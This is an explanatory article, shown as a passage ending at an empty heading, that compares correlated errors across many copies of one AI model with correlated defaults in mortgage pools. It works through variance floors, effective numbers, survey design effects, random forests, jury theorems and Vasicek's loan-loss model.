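# Correlated AI errors and the failure of diversification in finance

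## Shared and separate risks in loan pools and AI fleets

Diversification means spreading money over many investments so that no single failure does much harm. It protects well against problems that affect one investment at a time, such as a borrower's illness, but poorly against problems that affect all of them together, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold mortgage securities and rating agencies graded them as though a nationwide fall hardly mattered. Since about 2020, economists and regulators have asked whether people who rely on artificial intelligence are making a similar mistake. Thousands of firms can now use the same AI model for the same kind of decision, so a flaw in that model may affect all of them at once.

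### Loans, pools and securities

A borrower who stops repaying a loan is in default, and the lender loses whatever part of the debt it cannot recover. A mortgage is a loan secured by a house, which the lender can take and sell after a default. The lender's loss therefore depends on house prices as well as on the borrower.

Lenders often sell their mortgages to a bank or a government-backed agency, which pools thousands of them and issues mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the borrowers' payments. The issuer can divide these claims into tranches that bear losses in a set order, with the senior tranche last. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that is also sold in tranches. According to the FCIC, the US commission that investigated the financial crisis, bankers repackaged low investment-grade tranches from many mortgage-backed securities into CDOs,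 and most of the new tranches were rated triple-A, the top grade. The higher ratings made sense only if the original tranches were unlikely to fail together.

### Ten loans

Suppose a lender makes ten loans of $100,000 each. Each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting within the year, and a default costs the lender the whole sum. The mean, or expected value, is the average result over many such years, which here is one default and a loss of $100,000. The variance measures how widely the results scatter around the mean by averaging their squared distances from it. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the same scatter in the original units.

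If the loans are independent, meaning that one borrower's default doesn't change the probability that others default, the number of defaults has a variance of 0.9. The lender sees two or fewer defaults in 93% of years.

The ten borrowers might instead all live in a town with one large factory. In nine years out of ten the factory does well, and each borrower has a 5% chance of default. In the other one it lays off workers, and the chance is 55%. Averaged over all years, each loan still has a 10% chance of default, so the expected number of defaults a year is still one. An analyst who studied the loans one at a time would see no difference. But the variance more than triples, and the chance of five or more defaults in a year rises from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 14.

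Correlation measures this tendency to move together. The chance that any two of the loans both default is 1% if they are independent, 3.25% in the factory town, and 10% if they always default together. The factory town adds 2.25 percentage points to the independent figure, out of a possible 9, so the correlation is 2.25 divided by 9, or 0.25.

| | Independent loans | Factory town | All default or none |
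|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two loans | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean number of defaults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.9 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Chance of five or more defaults | 0.16% | 7.4% | 10% |

The factory is a common factor, a condition that affects every member of the pool at once. The level of house prices is a common factor for mortgages across a country.

### Diversifiable and systematic risk

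If the first lender made a thousand independent loans instead of ten, the standard deviation of its default rate would drop from 9.5 percentage points to less than one. In the factory town, it would drop only from 17 points to 15 and stay there, however many more residents borrowed. Diversifiable risk is specific to each member of a pool and shrinks as the pool grows, while systematic risk is shared by all members and remains when more are added.

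The economist Harry Markowitz made this limit part of investment theory. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) argued that "diversification cannot eliminate all variance" because returns are "too intercorrelated". The usual advice of the time was to maximize expected return, which taken literally means putting everything into the single most promising security. Markowitz rejected this, along with a milder version in which investors spread their money over all the securities tied for the highest expected return and relied on the law of large numbers to bring the actual return close to the expected one. A portfolio of sixty railway securities, for example, is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. An investor therefore has to consider how holdings move together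 as well as how many there are. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he called the resulting limit the "law of the average covariance" (covariance is correlation before it is rescaled to run between −1 and 1).

The word "systematic" comes from Sharpe (1964), who asked in *Capital Asset Prices* which risks a market pays people to bear. When a share's past returns are plotted against those of a well-diversified portfolio, the slope of the best-fitting straight line shows how strongly the share responds when the portfolio moves. Sharpe called the part of the share's variation that comes from this response systematic risk. He called the rest, which is uncorrelated with the portfolio and can be diversified away, the unsystematic component.

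Investors earn extra for bearing only the systematic part, and the reason is competition among buyers. Suppose a share offered a higher expected return merely because the company's fortunes hung on one lawsuit. Investors could buy a little of it alongside hundreds of other shares, feel almost nothing of the lawsuit and pocket the extra return. Their buying would push up the price, and a higher price for the same future income means a lower return, until the extra was gone. No one can do this with a recession, which hits the hundreds of other shares too, so the reward for bearing recession risk survives. Perold (2004), in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model*, put the idea bluntly: a risk that investors can diversify away is "in a very real way, not a risk at all". (Perold credits Jack Treynor, John Lintner and Jan Mossin with the theory alongside Sharpe.)

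Sharpe's theory assumes that everyone can borrow and lend at one rate and that all investors agree about every asset's prospects, assumptions he conceded were "undoubtedly unrealistic". The split between systematic and diversifiable risk is arithmetic and does not depend on them. An investor who mistakes systematic risk for diversifiable risk will accept too small a reward for it. Heitfield (2017) describes holders of structured securities, which include CDOs, as particularly exposed to systematic risk and to model risk, the danger that a faulty valuation method misjudges many or all of the assets at once. Pooling loans does not diversify away either risk, and a short historical record is a poor guide to their size.

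Systematic risk is easy to confuse with systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working, often because one failure spreads to others. A pension fund that owns shares in every company on the stock exchange bears plenty of systematic risk, and it will lose money in an ordinary recession even if the financial system keeps working. A payments firm whose computers crash because of an internal fault can cause a systemic failure with no common factor behind it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, make the same distinction in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that with AI, systematic risk can lead to systemic risk, because a model that many institutions share gives them a common exposure that can endanger the system.

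### Copies of a model and their errors

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on data. To run a model, a computer loads its parameters and processes an input. The developer can load the same parameters onto thousands of machines at once. Each running instance is a copy, and all the copies and deployments together form a fleet.

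Ten copies of a model have learned exactly the same things, whereas ten human loan officers went to different schools and learned from different bosses. The copies can still answer the same question differently, because each gets its own instructions and documents, and most systems choose their words with some randomness. Copies can therefore make errors separately as well as together, and researchers have to measure how often each happens.

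A copy makes an error when its output or action is wrong by the standard of its task, as when a claims system pays an invalid claim or a coding agent deletes a file that its user needed. An error corresponds to a default on a loan, since both are bad events with a probability and a severity. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the fraction of the debt that they would fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt each term for an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as producing text), multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can reach.

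Error correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), then means the same for two copies as correlation did for two loans. It does not capture constant bias, such as every copy valuing every house 3% too high, every day. This bias shifts the average but never varies, so it adds nothing to the variance or to ρ, although a bank that lends on those valuations still loses money. A bank can find such a bias by comparing enough valuations with sale prices. The concern about correlation is mainly with errors that are absent on most days and then appear in all copies at once.

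### The comparison as an argument

Set out in steps, the comparison between AI fleets and mortgage pools runs like this:

1. People who deploy AI systems judge the total risk as if errors in different deployments were independent.
2. Errors in different deployments have causes in common, such as the same parameters, the same training data or the same change in the inputs that the copies receive.
3. Errors with common causes coincide more often than independent errors do.
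4. The total risk is therefore larger than the deployers think, as the risk of mortgage pools was larger than their ratings implied.

Few people would explicitly endorse the first premise, that errors are independent, but they rely on it in ordinary calculations. A firm tests a model, finds that it errs in 1% of cases, and staffs its complaints desk to handle errors in 1% of cases every day. Or it has a second copy of the model check the first copy's work, multiplies 1% by 1%, and expects one undetected error in ten thousand cases.

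The second premise is hard to deny outright, since copies of one model have something in common. But how much they have in common matters, because the premise would be true whether ρ were 0.02 or 0.8, and those values call for very different precautions.

The conclusion is about how errors cluster and does not change the average number of errors. Clustering matters when simultaneous errors do more damage than the same errors spread over time, as when many banks misjudge the same asset in the same week and all try to sell it. It matters little to someone using AI to translate restaurant menus, because a hundred bad menus on one day do about as much harm as a hundred spread over a year. The comparison with mortgages in the last step is also only as strong as the historical case that correlation, more than bad lending itself, was what went wrong in 2008.

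### Who has drawn the comparison

Gensler and Bailey (2020) made an early and influential version of this argument in the working paper *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*. Gary Gensler was then a professor at MIT and Lily Bailey his research assistant; the following year Gensler became chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator. They argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that also underlies today's language models, could make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected, and could open gaps in regulation. A summary by Universität Hamburg (2021) lists monocultures, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones, first among the paper's channels of systemic risk.

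Gensler and Bailey traced five pathways from the technology to a fragile financial system. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, sets them out:

- **Data.** Industries tend to converge on a few dominant datasets, and models that learn from the same data are "likely to generate highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep".
- **Model design.** Models of similar construction may settle on the same strategies.
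- **Regulation.** Rules from an earlier era fit deep learning badly, and lightly regulated start-ups may adopt it fastest, which draws business away from supervised firms.
- **Algorithmic coordination.** Models at different firms may come to interact with one another, in ways that supervisors notice only afterwards.
- **User interfaces.** If many investors take advice from similar chatbots, their decisions may converge across a whole class of assets.

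The two drew their parallel with 2008 when discussing model design, and it differs a little from the four-step argument. They pointed to the financial sector's overreliance on three rating agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, in its dealings in CDOs. In that parallel, the AI model corresponds to the rating agency, a single source of judgment that many investors depend on, whereas in the loan version each copy of the model is like a borrower who may default. The rating-agency version is close to what Heitfield calls model risk. In both versions, one common factor underlies many decisions that look separate.

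Gensler and Bailey stated their view more firmly in some passages than in others. Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, which doubts the claim, quotes a sentence beginning "We hypothesize" that says deep learning may lead to increased systemic risk. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes a stronger one: "We conclude that deep learning is likely to increase systemic risks." "Hypothesis" seems the fairer word, because the paper appeared two years before ChatGPT, when there was little widespread use to measure.

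Gensler returned to this theme several times as a regulator. In a May 2023 keynote, he said that in times of stress "otherwise uncorrelated actors can suddenly become correlated", and gave the subprime mortgage market before 2008 as an example of risk management breaking down. Two months later, in the speech *Isaac Newton to AI* (2023), he warned of herding among firms that get the same signal from one base model. He said the usual checks on models would not be enough because they mainly address risks within a single firm. In Europe, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues raised the same concern in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), a note based on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

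Nagaraj and Lee have since developed the comparison in the most mathematical detail. They write that financial stability rests on the premise that distress is mostly specific to each institution, so the rest of the system can absorb it. A foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many firms build) undermines that premise when whole populations of agents run on it. In their model, the expected loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain floor, however large the fleet grows. They say that their numbers are illustrative and that no one has yet calibrated such a model to a real deployment, so the work shows what follows if the shared exposure is large but does not establish its size.

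*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 AI agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method. If all of them run on one language model, correlated errors could turn the apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". The danger is limited because the agents use conventional formulas that differ, and it lies mostly in the stage where language models judge the results. Using different models may help less than expected. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.77, which leaves a person who consults three of them "barely more diversified than one who consults one". The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had already proved that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available to each user individually. *Why Better Models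 Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) extends this work to trading agents whose decisions feed back into a shared market, where errors can compound over time.

Some evidence on herding points the other way. In experiments published by the Federal Reserve (2025), AI agents in a simulated market were less inclined to follow the crowd, and the researchers suggested that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles. The agents did herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximize profit. These results count against one of Gensler's fears, but they bear less on the four-step argument, because herding means that traders copy one another, while copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day without any information about what the others did.

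## How a small correlation sets a floor on the risk of a fleet

The lender in the factory town could not get the standard deviation of the default rate below about 15 percentage points, however many residents took out loans. The correlation there was 0.25, which is high, but much lower correlations also set a floor. In a fleet of thousands of copies, a correlation of 0.01 can account for almost all the variation in the fleet's average error.

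### The variance of an average

Suppose a bank runs n copies of a model, and each copy values one house a day. A copy's error is its valuation minus the price the house sells for. Assume for now that the errors average zero over time, that each has the same variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation σ), and that any two have the same correlation ρ. The bank cares about the average error across all n houses because n times that average is the total amount by which it has overvalued the houses it lends against.

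Start with the sum of the errors. Squaring a sum of n numbers produces n squares (each error times itself) and n(n − 1) cross-products (each error times another, counting both orders). Over many days, a square averages σ² and a cross-product averages ρσ², which is the covariance of two errors. The total therefore has variance

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

The average is the total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That gives

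σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n.

Writing (n − 1)/n as 1 − 1/n and collecting the terms gives the usual form:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The noise term, (1 − ρ)σ²/n, measures the diversifiable risk and shrinks towards zero as the fleet grows. The shared term, ρσ², measures the systematic risk. It doesn't contain n, so it stays the same for any fleet size and sets the floor. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) treats this floor as a classical result from the theory of portfolios and of combined predictors. The floor also explains the factory town example. A default with a 10% chance has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a correlation of 0.25, the floor is 0.0225, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

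A small ρ can have a large effect because there are far more cross-products than squares. Ten thousand copies have 10,000 squares and 99,990,000 cross-products. At ρ = 0.01, each cross-product contributes a hundredth as much as a square, but together the cross-products contribute 999,900σ², compared with 10,000σ² from the squares.

Another way to see it is to split each error into a shared part and a private part. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which is about choosing groups of language models, writes the case of equal correlations as

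√ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξ,

where U is a common factor, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is noise that differs from model to model, and both have a variance of 1. Averaging many copies cancels the ξs and leaves √ρ·U untouched, since every copy has the same U. (The paper applies this to a hidden score and counts an error when the score crosses a threshold, so its ρ is not quite the correlation between the yes-or-no errors.) When ρ is 0.01, the common factor supplies 1% of each copy's variance, which sounds negligible. But √0.01 is 0.1, so the factor typically moves every copy by a tenth of a standard deviation, all in the same direction.

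### The effective number

A fleet of m independent copies would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated fleet and solving for m gives the effective number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the effective number is about 99. The average of all 10,000 errors then has a standard deviation of about 0.1σ, ten times the 0.01σ it would have if the errors were independent.

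In the table below, each cell shows the effective number, followed by the standard deviation of the average as a multiple of σ.

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (0.32) | 9.2 (0.33) | 6.9 (0.38) | 3.6 (0.53) |
| 100 | 100 (0.10) | 50 (0.14) | 17 (0.24) | 4.8 (0.46) |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (0.01) | 99 (0.10) | 20 (0.22) | 5.0 (0.45) |
| Ceiling | none | 100 | 20 | 5 |

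A correlation of 0.01 between copies' errors is negligible in a fleet of ten copies but not in a fleet of 10,000. The shared and independent parts of the risk are equal when the number of copies, n, is about 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.01, the shared part starts to dominate at around a hundred copies. At ρ = 0.2, going from a hundred copies to ten thousand barely reduces the risk.

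Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) observed this ceiling in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. When they increased the number of agents trading on one model from 5 to 40, the effective number of agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, close to what the formula predicts for the correlation they measured.

The effective number only compares variances of averages, but people easily read more into it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated an effective number of about 3.5 for ten AI judges. They warned that this neither predicts how often a majority of the ten is right nor implies that three or four judges could replace them.

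### From the average to the total

A firm that handles complaints or pays for mistakes needs to know the total number of errors. The total is n times the average, so its standard deviation is n times the average's. This is √n·σ for independent errors, but close to n√ρ·σ for correlated errors in a large fleet, which grows in proportion to the fleet's size.

A firm that runs 10,000 copies of a model, each processing one insurance claim a day with a 1% error rate, expects 100 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and a complaints desk that can handle 130 errors a day will very rarely fall behind. If the correlation ρ between any two copies' errors is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100. For example, a model has exactly this correlation, and still a 1% error rate in the long run, if it gets 0.9% of claims wrong on ninety-nine days out of a hundred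 and 10.9% wrong on the other day. The desk then gets about 90 complaints on an ordinary day and about 1,090 on the bad one.

Growth doesn't help this firm as much as it might hope. At a million copies, it expects 10,000 errors a day. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 100, or 1% of the expected number. With ρ = 0.01, it is about 10,000, as large as the expected number. Insurers rely on larger pools having proportionally smaller deviations from expected losses, but here that proportion stops falling as the fleet grows.

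### Why a single pair reveals so little

An auditor who suspected a common factor might compare two of the copies. In 10,000 days, both would err on the same day about once if their errors were independent and about twice if ρ = 0.01. Even with those 27 years of records, the auditor would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

Errors measured in dollars carry more information than right-or-wrong scores, but the auditor would still need many observations. An estimated correlation close to zero has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of paired observations. The auditor would therefore need about 40,000 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.005, half the size of the correlation in question.

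A small correlation is much easier to detect in fleet totals than by comparing copies two at a time. The correlation multiplies the variance of the daily total by about a hundred, so if the common factor shifts a little every day, two weeks of totals would be enough to show that the errors aren't independent. A firm that wants to estimate a small ρ should therefore look at how its totals vary as well as comparing pairs of copies. But this method also fails when the common factor rarely moves. In the claims example, the totals look just like those of independent copies until the first bad day.

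### Adding constant bias

So far the errors have averaged zero. A constant bias b in every copy leaves the variance of the average unchanged but puts the average off target by b. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct value, includes both:

mean squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

With σ = 1, b = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bias and the shared variation each contribute 0.01 to the mean squared error. The independent noise contributes 0.000099, about 0.5% of the total. Doubling the fleet would reduce the error by about 0.25%, whereas removing the bias would cut it almost in half.

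Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this three-way split to real answers. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to hundreds of Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into the model's overall bias, the further error shared by all of that model's answers to the same question, and the noise left in each answer. The second part was by far the largest source of variation.

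They also showed that the floor applies to more than simple averages. If all the answers to a question are too high by the same amount, their median is too high by that amount, and so is a trimmed mean, which discards the extreme answers before averaging. No rule of this type can remove an error that every answer contains. Outside information can remove some of it. When the two researchers corrected the models using questions with known answers, the overall bias disappeared, but the correction was a straight-line adjustment and left the question-by-question errors in place.

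Whether an error counts as constant bias depends on the cases under study. If a model undervalues every house during a one-month boom, the error is a constant bias in that month's records but shared variation in ten years of records, because it comes and goes. A bank that measured ρ using only that month's records would miss this shared variation.

ρ can also fall while the floor stays the same. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that making an agent worse can lower its correlation with the others without reducing the shared error. Suppose each copy has shared variance of 0.01 and private variance of 0.99, so that ρ is 0.01. If the operator adds random noise until the private variance is 1.99, ρ drops to 0.005 and the ceiling on the effective number rises from 100 to 200. The floor is still 0.01, because it equals ρσ² and the added noise halves ρ but doubles σ².

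### Surveys, forests and juries

Survey statisticians used this formula long before fleets of AI models existed. Interviewers save on travel by visiting many households in one village, but neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the fiftieth interview there adds less information than the first. Leslie Kish called the resulting increase in variance the design effect. For a village with n interviews, it is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the expression that divides n in the effective number.

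Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, calculated design effects for eight surveys in five countries. The correlation within clusters, ρ, usually falls between 0 and 0.2. With 50 interviews per cluster, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 5.9, and a ρ of 0.01 gives 1.49. They recommended using ρ from one survey to plan the next, because the design effect changes with the size of the clusters. The same advice suits AI fleets. A design effect measured on five copies has to be converted into ρ before it can be applied to a fleet of 10,000. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) already uses Kish's formula for the votes of five language models.

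Survey researchers can gain precision by visiting more villages, but a fleet that runs on one model has no equivalent option. A survey of 200 villages with 50 interviews each has 10,000 members, and if the villages are independent of one another and ρ is 0.01 within each, its effective number is about 6,700. Ten thousand copies that all depend on one common factor are like 10,000 interviews in one village.

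The same floor appears in random forests, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their characteristics, and randomness in how the trees grow makes them differ. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) proved that a forest's error approaches a limit as it gains trees. For forests that predict a number and whose trees have no overall bias, he also proved that the mean squared error is at most the average tree's error multiplied by the average correlation between the trees' errors. This bound is the floor ρσ² in different notation.

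Breiman could adjust the correlation by limiting how many characteristics each tree considered at each branch. With fewer to choose from, the trees became less alike, but each was also a worse predictor. One of his tests used simulated data with 1,000 characteristics and ten categories:

| Characteristics considered at each branch | Correlation between trees | Error of an average tree | Error of the forest |
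|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 65% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 0.065 | 60% | 2.8% |

The forest with the lowest correlation did worst, although it was still improving slowly when he stopped adding trees. The other forests had better trees, which more than made up for their higher correlation. Someone who chooses AI systems only for low ρ could likewise give up too much accuracy and end up with a worse fleet. Still, trees that are wrong 60% of the time can produce a forest that is wrong less than 3% of the time, but only because their mistakes are nearly independent.

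The same problem arises in juries and elections. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) examined correlated votes. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017), the 1992 journal version of Ladha's paper showed that the large-group result still holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extended this to many other voting rules, on the condition that the average covariance becomes small as the population grows.

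A fixed ρ above zero fails that condition. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time and ρ is 0.01. The share of correct votes then has a standard deviation of at least √(0.01 × 0.24), or about 5 percentage points, however large the electorate. The majority is wrong whenever that share falls more than 10 points below its average. If the shared swings follow a bell curve, this happens about one time in fifty even in a very large electorate. With 10,000 independent voters, the same fall would be twenty standard deviations. Pivato also describes a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that fits AI closely. If all voters rely on a small set of unreliable sources, even a huge electorate can be no more reliable than those sources.

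### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes equal variances, equal correlations and equal weights. Real fleets have none of these, but most of the result survives.

When the variances differ, the variance of an equally weighted average is the average variance divided by n, plus the average covariance multiplied by (1 − 1/n). The floor is the average covariance, as in Markowitz's law. Multiplying the average correlation by the average variance can give the wrong answer. Suppose half the copies in a large fleet do easy valuations, with uncorrelated errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The other half do hard valuations, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.04 with each other. Errors in one half are uncorrelated with errors in the other. The average correlation is 0.01 and the average variance is 5, so multiplying them gives 0.05. The true floor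 is 0.09, because the copies with correlated errors also make the larger errors.

When some deployments handle more money than others, each is weighted by its share of the money, and the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/n in the noise term. A single deployment with half the money makes that sum at least 0.25, so even the diversifiable risk stays large however many small deployments are added. The shared term does not change as long as all the correlations are equal. Kish's intuitive formula for surveys covers both unequal weights and clusters, and Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) later derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*.

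Negative correlation would help, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ten copies with a correlation of −0.05 between every pair would have an effective number of 18. But a variance can't be negative, so if every pair has the same correlation, ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). The limit is −1 for two copies, about −0.11 for ten, and about −0.0001 for 10,000, because the members of a large group can't all err in opposite directions from one another. Individual pairs can still have strongly negative correlations if the group splits into camps. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.33 between honest trading agents and agents instructed to bet against the truth. Markets with five of each were less accurate than markets with nine honest agents and one saboteur.

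A weak correlation across a whole fleet can reduce its effective number more than a strong correlation within small groups. A fleet of 10,000 copies in groups of about eleven, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and zero between groups, has an effective number of about 1,700. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01 instead, the effective number is 99. The strong correlation would look far more alarming to someone examining a few neighbouring copies, but each copy shares it with only ten others, while it shares the weak one with 9,999. The average correlation over all pairs in the grouped fleet is therefore about 0.0005, one-twentieth of that in the other fleet.

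The average correlation over all pairs determines the variance, but not everything else a deployer may care about. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. Chen proved that two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models are wrong at once.

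## How correlation changes the chance of very large joint losses

The insurance firm with 10,000 copies, a 1% error rate and ρ = 0.01 had about 90 errors on an ordinary day and about 1,090 on one day in a hundred. Another firm with the same error rate and ρ could make hardly any errors on half its days and about 200 a day on the other half. Both firms average 100 errors a day, with a standard deviation of about 100. A complaints desk that can handle 300 errors a day would always cope at the second firm, but at the first it would have more errors than it could handle every few months.

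When the harm comes from many failures at once, a deployer needs to know about the tail of the distribution, meaning the rare, worst outcomes. The mean and variance constrain the tail only loosely. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, took a pool of 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 0.0766 between any two defaults. The lender expects 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 61. Given only these figures, the chance of 200 or more defaults could be anywhere from zero to 14%. The extreme cases are artificial, since they allow only three possible numbers of defaults. But requiring defaults to be independent once the state of the economy is fixed lowers the upper limit only to 10.5%. To narrow the range further, an analyst has to specify how the common factor, here the state of the economy, behaves.

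### Vasicek's model

The standard way to calculate the chance of very large joint losses came from a business that failed. In the 1980s the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek joined a company that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool. To set the terms, he had to work out how likely many borrowers were to default together. According to *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), the banks weren't interested, but Vasicek's mathematics circulated privately. That history's title repeats a magazine's verdict on later versions of the model. Vasicek gave the result in a confidential note, *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991), and published it in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002).

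Vasicek started from the economist Robert Merton's idea that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. In the model, each company has a score that says how well its assets have done. The lender sees who defaults but not the scores, so they are hidden. Each score follows a bell curve (the normal, or Gaussian, distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and splits into a shared and a private part, as the copies' errors did earlier:

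score = √r·Y + √(1 − r)·Z.

Here Y is the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and Z is the part specific to each score. The correlation between any two scores is r, which is a different quantity from ρ, the correlation between the failures.

A company with failure rate p fails if its score falls below a threshold. Let N(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z, and let N⁻¹ be its inverse, which turns a share into a position on the curve. The threshold is N⁻¹(p). For a failure rate of 2%, it is −2.05, because 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.05 standard deviations below the mean.

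Now fix the common factor at some value Y. A company fails if its private part is low enough to take the total below the threshold, and the chance of that is

p(Y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √r·Y) / √(1 − r) ).

With Y fixed, only the private parts still vary, and they are independent. In a very large pool they average out, so the share of members that fail is simply p(Y). A lower Y means a higher failed share, so the distribution of Y gives the distribution of the failed share:

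chance that the failed share is at most x = N( (√(1 − r)·N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √r ).

In the worst period out of 1,000, Y is −3.09, the value that a normally distributed variable falls below one time in a thousand. If r is 0.20, the common factor adds √0.20 × −3.09, or −1.38, to every score. A member's score then falls below −2.05 if its private part is below −0.67. That part has a standard deviation of 0.89, so about 23% of the pool fails.

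### A pool with a 2% failure rate

The table applies the formula to a pool whose members each fail 2% of the time. The first column is for 10,000 independent members, and the other columns assume a very large pool. If that pool had 10,000 members instead, the parts private to each member would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the bad-period figures.

| | Independent | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.20 |
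|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failed share | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Median period | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Worst 1 period in 100 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Worst 1 period in 1,000 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Correlation between failures (ρ) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.036 |

At r = 0.20, the failed share is 1.1% or less in half of all periods, although the average is still 2%. A few very bad periods account for much of that average, so someone who watched this pool for only a few periods would probably conclude that it was safer than it is.

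An analyst who knows the standard deviation will still underestimate very large losses if they assume that the failed share follows a bell curve. At r = 0.20 the standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points, and a bell curve would put the failed share in the worst 1 period in 1,000 at about 10%, less than half the true figure. Vasicek gives a more extreme example, with a default rate of 1% and r = 0.4. A lender who wants enough capital for all but 1 period in 1,000 would set aside 3.1 standard deviations if they assumed a bell curve, but they need 11.

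### Correlated scores and correlated failures

In the bottom row of the table, the pool loses almost a quarter of its members in the worst 1 period in 1,000, even though the correlation between failures is only 0.036. At r = 0.20, two members fail together 0.11% of the time, nearly three times as often as the 0.04% for independent members. The correlation is still small because, as in the factory town, it compares that increase with the largest possible one, from 0.04% to 2%, which would occur if members always failed together.

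At a failure rate of 2%, an error correlation of ρ = 0.01 corresponds to an r of about 0.07. The share that fails in the worst 1 period in 1,000 is then about 10%, five times the average.

The correlation between failures also changes with the length of the period, even if the correlation between scores stays the same. *On Default Correlation* (Li 2000) gives an example in which the scores of two companies have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation between their defaults is 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over a year, because defaults are more common over longer periods. Anyone who quotes a correlation between failures should therefore also give the failure rate and the period.

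Lenders have often estimated r from changes in companies' asset values, which they infer from share prices. Frye (2008), in *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model*, argued that this tends to overstate the risk. A company whose assets fall short of its debts may survive because its bank lends it more, while a company with sound assets may default because it runs out of cash. If such events happen at random, joint defaults are rarer than one would expect from the asset values. Frye also found that a company's correlation with other companies starts to fall about five months before it defaults, as problems specific to it become more important.

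Frye instead used actual US defaults from 1983 to 2003 and estimated r at 5.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% to 10.8%. In a pool with an average failure rate of 2%, the rate in the worst 1 period in 1,000 would be 6% at the low end of that interval and 14% at the high end. So two decades of records left the size of a severe loss uncertain by more than a factor of two, even if the model was right. An operator who estimated r for an AI fleet from a stand-in for failure, such as the confidence each copy reports, could make the same mistake as the lenders.

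### The same model for an AI fleet

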